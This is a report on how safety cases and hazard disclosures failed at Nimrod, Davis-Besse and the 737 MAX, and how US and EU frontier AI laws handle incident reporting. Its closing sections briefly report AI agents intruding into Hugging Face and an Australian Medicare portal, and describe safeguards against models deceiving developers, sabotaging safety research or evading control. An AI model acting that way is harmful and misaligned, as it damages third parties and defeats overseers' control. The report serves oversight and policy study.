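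The danger built up over about 20 years, as the Nimrod's makers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that by then fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees in a bay with no fire suppression. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s hadn't alarmed anyone enough to change the design.

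From September 2002, new regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the defence company whose predecessors had built the Nimrod, did the first two phases of that aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the crash.

According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Open hazards were ones BAE hadn't finished dealing with, and unclassified ones had no risk rating. The groups overlap, because the fire hazard from the duct (H73) was in both, so the share of hazards with something unfinished was at least 40% but below 70%. For many of these, BAE had only vaguely recommended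 "further work".

BAE handed the work over at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the misleading impression that the task was properly complete and ready for sign-off, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

BAE's staff may still have believed that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A manager could believe this while knowing that the analysis was unfinished, and the belief probably made the omission seem harmless.

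### The ministry's team and its independent adviser

The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team was BAE's customer and the main check on its work. It put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision, ignored parts of its own safety plan and didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It also involved too few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Haddon-Cave later said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

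After accepting BAE's work, the team had to assess the remaining hazards itself. It rated H73, the fatal hazard, as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called inadequate and unrealistic. BAE's omission can't explain that rating, because the team knew about the hazard and misjudged it.

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and its customer was the ministry, not BAE. But QinetiQ never established what its role was, and the ministry's team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, where its staff asked no searching questions. It later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

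If QinetiQ had picked five hazards at random and asked BAE to show how it had closed each one, it would probably have found the gaps. With 40% of hazards open, the chance of picking only closed ones would have been 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With ten hazards it would have been below 1%. BAE knew more than its overseers mainly because none of them looked at the work. The auditors of state IT projects who missed an impossible deadline in a training plan made a similar mistake.

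Another warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake-up call". The ministry's support organisation was reorganising at the time and trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the review on organisational causes, covers these cuts, as well as concerns dating from 1998 about the Nimrod's future airworthiness. Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals: three at BAE, three on the ministry's team, two at QinetiQ and two successive heads of defence logistics.

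### How BAE and the ministry responded

BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. It had some basis for saying this, because most of the wreckage had disappeared and a coroner had disagreed with Haddon-Cave about where the fuel came from. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and British and American military and civil accident investigators had confirmed the Board of Inquiry's main conclusions. Where the fuel came from also does not affect whether BAE had finished its hazard analysis.

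BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised "unreservedly", in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), published the day after the review. Failing to follow procedures is a much less serious charge than deliberately not telling a customer about open hazards. Haddon-Cave had found BAE "a company in denial" throughout his review, according to the press report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

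The Ministry of Defence also apologised. It had already stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, says the review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying independently.

### The argument over safety cases

Critics have used Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

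Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, several of which concern who writes them and why. Project teams routinely outsourced the writing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The consultants wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and tended to reach the conclusions the customer wanted. Auditors then checked whether the writers had followed the right process, but seldom whether the argument was sound.

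He pointed out that these complaints weren't new. Lord Cullen had heard similar ones in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, when a former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, on seven traps in writing safety cases. Two of them closely fit Nimrod. One is claiming that all known hazards are under control while referring the reader to a hazard log where their status is less clear. The other is having people who can build a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

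*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identifies in safety cases. Someone trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson also argued that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

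*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes Leveson's claim about accident rates. Her argument is weak in any case, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and governments have often introduced safety cases after a disaster. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accepted in 2020 that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but rejected some other criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development.

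Nimrod is ambiguous evidence about safety cases. The fire hazard had existed for more than 30 years before BAE began the safety case, so the older methods had missed it too. But the finished document may have reassured people who would otherwise have kept looking. Haddon-Cave believed that military safety cases had given people a false sense of security, but he still called the method "invaluable". He wanted the ministry to write shorter documents in-house, with help from the people who operated the aircraft, and to call them "Risk Cases" so that writers wouldn't start by assuming the aircraft were safe.

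Regulators have mostly taken the same view. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the method and uses Nimrod to illustrate its pitfalls. ONR, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the same pitfalls. Neither document shows that the warnings have made safety cases more accurate.

### Davis-Besse

The overseer in the Nimrod case could have read the reports, whereas the hazard at Davis-Besse was on top of a working reactor, and nobody could inspect it properly without shutting down the plant.

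In 2001, operators of several American reactors found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor head, the thick steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor could rapidly lose cooling water. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators how they had inspected their nozzles, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect again by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling in spring 2002.

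To justify waiting, FirstEnergy told the NRC that it had looked at the reactor head during earlier shutdowns and found no sign of leaking nozzles. Its answers made the inspections sound more complete than they were, because thick deposits had hidden part of the head. These were boric acid, which cooling water leaves behind when it leaks and dries. Workers failed to remove all the deposits in 2000, and the plant's photographs from that shutdown showed rust-coloured deposits running down the head.

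NRC staff doubted FirstEnergy enough to draft an order that would have closed its Davis-Besse plant. In late November 2001, the agency instead accepted a compromise and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had done this largely to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses, and that it had in effect been demanding absolute proof of a safety problem before acting. A 2004 GAO report found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

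The NRC was therefore partly misled, as South Carolina's overseers were about the V.C. Summer reactors, and partly unwilling to act on its doubts. An operator's incomplete answers do more harm when the regulator assumes that a plant may keep running until someone proves it unsafe.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle accidentally found a large cavity after noticing that the nozzle had moved and clearing away the deposits around it. The acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. NBC News' *Nuclear plant owner fined $28 million* reports that investigations by the company and the NRC concluded that the hole had been growing for at least four years and that managers had ignored the evidence because they were focused on profits. The NRC had wanted an inspection for cracks by December, but neither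 it nor the company had been looking for a hole of this kind.

### Who knew that the answers were false

In January 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). It signed the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), which suspends the case while the company meets certain conditions. FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

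In a statement on the same day, NRC (2006) blamed FirstEnergy's failure to ensure that its information was complete. The agency could apply its accuracy rule, 10 CFR 50.9, without proving intent. It had already fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine until then. According to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*, $450,000 of that (about 8%) was for misleading the NRC about the cleaning and inspection of the reactor head in 2000, and most of the fine was for the violations that led to the damage.

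Deciding which individuals had lied was harder. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) reports that a grand jury charged two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a former contractor, Rodney Cook. Siemaszko had presented himself as the whistleblower. Juries later convicted both former employees of some charges and acquitted Cook. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and 200 hours of community service, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

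The NRC had also banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years. In 2009, one of its licensing boards overturned the ban because the NRC's staff hadn't proved that he knew the answers were false. The NRC's order accused him of actual knowledge, whereas the criminal jury could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

### What Boeing told the training evaluators

Part of the regulator already had the information about the 737 MAX that another part lacked. Two of these airliners crashed within five months: Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

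Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles. MCAS was meant to compensate by automatically pushing the nose down. It relied on a single sensor on each flight, and in both accidents a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

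Boeing had a strong reason to keep pilot training short. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX after a computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. In its final report of September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training.

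The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left the decision on training to its Aircraft Evaluation Group. Boeing initially told the group that MCAS would operate only in rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended the system to almost the whole speed range, including the low speeds after take-off. According to the statement of facts Boeing accepted in January 2021, two of its technical pilots learned of this change and concealed it from the group.

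One of them, Mark Forkner, found MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator in November 2016 and wrote to his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". On that account, his earlier statements were honest errors, and the accusation concerns what he did next. In January 2017 he asked the evaluation group to leave MCAS out of its report on training. The report, published that July, did not mention MCAS and required only the computer course. Airlines' manuals and training materials also omitted MCAS.

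Boeing had told other FAA officials, who decided whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards, that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The training evaluators didn't learn this until after the Lion Air crash. A 2019 review of the certification by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments and to disconnected groups, so few people could understand what the system did.

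### Boeing employees who certified for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers do some of the certification work. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has approved designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers, but they had a duty to represent the FAA's interests. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw more than 1,000 of them.

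The FAA initially kept more of the MAX work but handed much of it to Boeing as the project went on, including the safety assessment of MCAS. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the agency.

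In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee obtained the results from a whistleblower. Employees under pressure may have been more likely to reply than others, or less likely because they were afraid. The survey also measured only what employees perceived, so it doesn't show how often pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. But the fear of reporting is important because the FAA relied on these employees to tell it when Boeing pressured them.

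In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of Boeing's unit members, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to openness. Boeing had changed the unit's management by February 2024, when an expert panel reported to the FAA. The panel thought that the changes had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

Delegation is defensible. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than the FAA's did, manufacturers have used employees to certify many aircraft without similar accidents, and the FAA would have needed far more staff to do all the work itself. But delegation also reduces the regulator's independence, most of all when a system is novel and the regulator has misjudged its importance.

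### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the evaluation group, and agreed to defer prosecution. The $2.5 billion settlement included a $243.6 million criminal penalty and $500 million for the families of those who died. The rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Many of the families rejected that description.

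Forkner was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had admitted that he deceived the FAA, but prosecutors, whose account centred on him, couldn't prove that he had committed a crime. As at Davis-Besse, it was easier to show that a company had given false information than to show what one person knew.

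In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025, prosecutors made a new agreement under which Boeing would avoid prosecution and pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest but lacked the authority to refuse it. Relatives of the victims asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

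### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The US Navy changed its own checking after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. The likely cause was a burst pipe joint that let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in October 2003 that *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. *Thresher* went to sea even though 14% of the tested joints were below standard, a rate that would mean more than 400 defective joints among the 3,000.

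The Navy set up SUBSAFE within months. The programme covers only what a submarine needs to keep water out and to return to the surface if water gets in. For each item it covers, it requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact based on measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify. To show that a joint is sound, the shipyard needs the test record, the material certificate and the names of those who did the work; an engineer's assurance isn't enough. Without these records, the shipyard must treat the joint as unproven, even if it is probably fine.

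SUBSAFE also divides decisions between people with different jobs:

- The *programme manager* is responsible for cost, schedule and delivery.
- The *technical authority* sets the standards and decides whether any departure from them is acceptable. The programme manager can choose only among options that the technical authority has approved.
- The *safety and quality office* checks that the evidence exists and audits shipyards, suppliers and finished submarines.

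Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, no single authority can certify a submarine. By contrast, the Nimrod team managed the aircraft's budget, accepted BAE's work and rated the remaining hazards itself. Under rules like SUBSAFE's, an open hazard without evidence would have delayed certification unless a separate authority had accepted the risk.

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and didn't have SUBSAFE certification. The improvement is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of it, because submarine design, training and materials also changed greatly over the century. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* nevertheless recommended the Navy's approach as an example for NASA.

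Evidence that looks objective can still be false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarine hulls between 1985 and 2017. Prosecutors counted at least 240 batches with false results. The Navy therefore accepted falsified test records for most of SUBSAFE's history. A colleague discovered altered records in 2017. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about discrepancies but at first suggested that they weren't due to fraud. A court sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison in 2022.

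The Navy reported no hull failure from these castings, perhaps because its designs include generous safety margins. But the case shows that a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it. Unannounced retests of a few castings, like the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, could have exposed the fraud decades earlier. SUBSAFE is also easier to apply to a weld than to a judgement about how pilots will react to unfamiliar software, because nobody can check that judgement by inspecting a part.

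### Why these cases can't give a rate of misreporting

Accurate reports seldom lead to an inquiry, so these cases have the same selection problem as the A-12 and V.C. Summer. Investigators examined Nimrod and the 737 MAX because people had died, and Davis-Besse because a repair exposed the cavity. Nobody knows how many other safety cases customers accepted without reading. Haddon-Cave described the dozen faults he listed as general problems in military safety cases, which suggests that they were common, but he didn't say how many cases had them.

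Investigators also know the outcome. An open hazard looks far more alarming after a fire than it did as one line on a long list, so readers can easily overestimate how obvious the warning was. Where investigators choose to start their account also affects who gets blamed. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website and a weak source, disputes Haddon-Cave's decision to date the decline in airworthiness from 1998 and his criticism of particular officers.

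To estimate how often reports are inaccurate, researchers would need to check a whole group of them, including those that nobody suspected. The NRC's 2001 request offered a rare chance to do this because it went to the operators of all 69 American reactors of the same general type, and inspectors later examined most of those reactors' heads more closely. Attention went to Davis-Besse because the hole was there, but comparing every operator's answer with the inspection results would show how often the answers were wrong.

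## What AI developers must report, and how the incidents of 2026 were disclosed

BAE, FirstEnergy and Boeing reported to public bodies that could ground an aircraft or keep a reactor shut. In the United States, frontier AI developers report to state offices that can't stop them from training or releasing a model. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The first evidence of how these laws work comes from a dispute over one OpenAI release and from several incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

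### Who must report what

California's law, SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, a large developer must provide four things:

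- *A safety framework.* The developer must publish one, follow it and review it at least once a year.
- *A transparency report.* With each new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.
- *Summaries on internal use.* Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
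- *Incident reports.* It must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

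New York and Illinois borrowed much of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version of New York's law to 27 March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. The Illinois law, SB 315, dates from July 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's text uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that summaries on internal use go to the state's emergency management agency.

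In the European Union, the AI Act binds developers directly, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarise the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which depend on the harm:

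- two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
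| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Regular summaries | General framework; detailed reports only for models placed on the market |
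| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties and starting date come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the maximum European penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, and that requirement starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

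For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European penalty of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, while the American cap of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue. As the earlier example of a $20 million delay showed, a $1 million penalty alone may be too small to deter concealment. But a state could count several violations in one case, and a lawsuit would also embarrass the company, so a company that is caught may lose well over $1 million.

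Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were tougher. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), legislators made concessions to the bill's opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits, limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removing internal-use assessments from the documents that developers must publish. New York also cut its maximum penalties, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

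### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their safety framework. The ban can apply to a blog post or an interview because it isn't limited to what developers tell the state.

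The ban has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose a company announces that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and this turns out to be wrong:

- If the company ran sensible tests and believed the results, the exception probably protects it.
- If it sincerely believed the claim but had never tested it, it acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.
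- If it knew that the model had failed one test and described only the tests that the model passed, a court could find the announcement misleading even though every sentence about those tests was true.

The law therefore covers falsification and some selective omissions, but excuses reasonable honest errors. It may also work better against optimistic bias than the federal criminal law on false statements, because California's Attorney General could argue that a claim was unreasonable given the company's evidence, even if the writer believed it.

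The NRC's accuracy rule is stricter because it also requires completeness and makes no exception for good faith. An AI developer that says nothing about a hazard breaks California's ban only if the omission makes another of its statements misleading, although its transparency report must still include the required summaries. A reasonable argument for the softer rule is that tests of AI models are far less mature than tests of valves, and developers would probably publish fewer forecasts if they were liable for every mistaken one.

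SB 53's ban and incident deadline apply to all frontier developers, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year could break either rule without facing a fine under SB 53. New York's act has the same gap. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

### Why regulators may not know which systems exist

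Developers often use a model themselves before they release it, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. After a model's release, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but almost nobody outside the company sees a model that only its employees use.

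California's quarterly summaries give the state some information about these models, but only the developer's own account. Neither California nor New York requires the developer to hand over the test results behind a summary, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for verifying it. The laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. A company could reasonably disagree with the state about whether 50 engineers trying out a model for a month counts as extensive use.

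The duty to send summaries applies to "any assessment" that the developer makes, but the law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the research institute LawAI, warn that rules like this reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. A large developer can't stop assessing altogether, because it must have and follow a framework that explains how it assesses internal use. But it writes that framework itself, so it has some choice over how much it finds out, like the sender in Pei's model.

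Internal models also change between reports. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change minor, the company has no duty to disclose any of them before the next summary.

From 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that gives its addresses, owners and contacts. The state will then know which companies it oversees, but the statement doesn't have to list their models. California has no register of developers. In Europe, a developer must submit detailed reports on a model's abilities only when it puts the model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's procedures.

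Giving officials the power to demand documents would not fully solve this, because they have to know what to ask for, and Chubu's regulator did not. Kwon and Casper contrast AI developers with American nuclear plants, where the regulator keeps its own inspectors on site.

California's summaries are also confidential. The state exempts them from its public-records law and restricts them to officials with a specific need to see them. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is plausible for a document about how a model might evade control. But outsiders then can't compare what a company told the state with what later emerges. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and employees' warnings to other parts of government, but the provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. New York's law explicitly lets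 its office share both incident reports and summaries.

That leaves employees as the most likely source of a correction, as they were at Hamaoka. California protects staff who assess or manage serious risks if they report a danger to the Attorney General or to federal authorities, and its general labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. New York's act has no such provisions. SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois goes further than California by requiring one.

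### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. A watchdog group then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which had been in effect for about five weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

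The watchdog The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at the high level to keep a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card published with the model.

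The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, since the model's less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

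The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI's rule means. OpenAI's admission that the rule is ambiguous could help it against a charge of making a misleading statement, because it could argue that it described its compliance in good faith and on a reasonable reading. But SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. The law separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and has no exception for a company that misunderstood its rules. A court would have to decide which reading was right.

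It would also help to know when OpenAI adopted its reading of the rule. If internal documents from before the release show staff applying the rule this way, the system card explained an existing policy. If staff had expected to need the safeguards and the new reading appeared shortly before the launch, the claim of compliance would look much worse. In the V.C. Summer case, investigators used memos and emails to settle a similar question.

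California's Attorney General could seek such documents, but his office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained that the law requires little more of developers than to adopt a voluntary plan and be honest about it. By contrast, the factories in Gujarat couldn't choose their own pollution limits or decide afterwards what the limits meant.

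### Late detection and late reporting

The incidents of 2026 are a better test of how quickly bad news gets out, because some of them have dates for each step. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) catalogues 18 incidents involving AI agents, each with a public first-hand account. The table gives the paper's dates for the main cases outside the laboratory and adds dates for an incident at an Australian Medicare portal. A dash marks a date missing from this timeline.

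| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 10–12 July | 20 July, after warning signs in late May | – (Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself) | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | – |
| Three attempts on public data providers, two of them linked to OpenAI | 25 May to 21 June | – | – | 2026, by Transluce, an independent laboratory |
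| Anthropic: three cases during cybersecurity tests | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth case | – | Between 30 July and 9 September | – | 9 September |

The April date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's report on the company's disclosure in July 2026.

The delay between an event and its disclosure has two parts. *Detection delay* runs from the event to the developer's discovery of it, and *reporting delay* runs from the discovery to the disclosure. A long detection delay suggests poor monitoring, while a long reporting delay may mean the developer was still investigating or was reluctant to tell anyone.

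In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI found out in August, so it took between 44 and 74 days to detect the incident and another 10 to 40 to report it. Late detection therefore accounts for at least half of the delay and perhaps nearly nine-tenths of it. If OpenAI had told the government 72 hours after learning of the incident, the government would still have waited between 47 and 77 days.

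The reporting delay is harder to excuse if OpenAI knew by early August than if it found out at the end of the month. An investigation can easily take ten days, but a government responsible for a health service would want a preliminary warning well before 40 days had passed.

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face eight days after it ended and published the connection the next day. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing whose model was responsible, so OpenAI could have concealed its own role but not the incident.

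OpenAI's record looks worse because one of its internal teams noticed problematic behaviour by the agents in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. Raising it inside the company did not lead to an adequate response. If an overseer had received a report within 15 days of those first signs, it would have known of the problem about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. As with the A-12's cost forecasts, the people who could have acted on the information either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it.

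California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when they discover it. If a company notices something odd and doesn't look further, the 15 days may never start. The nuclear industry's two-day rule has the same weakness. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts to run once a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by putting off a conclusion, but it still depends on someone in the company learning the facts.

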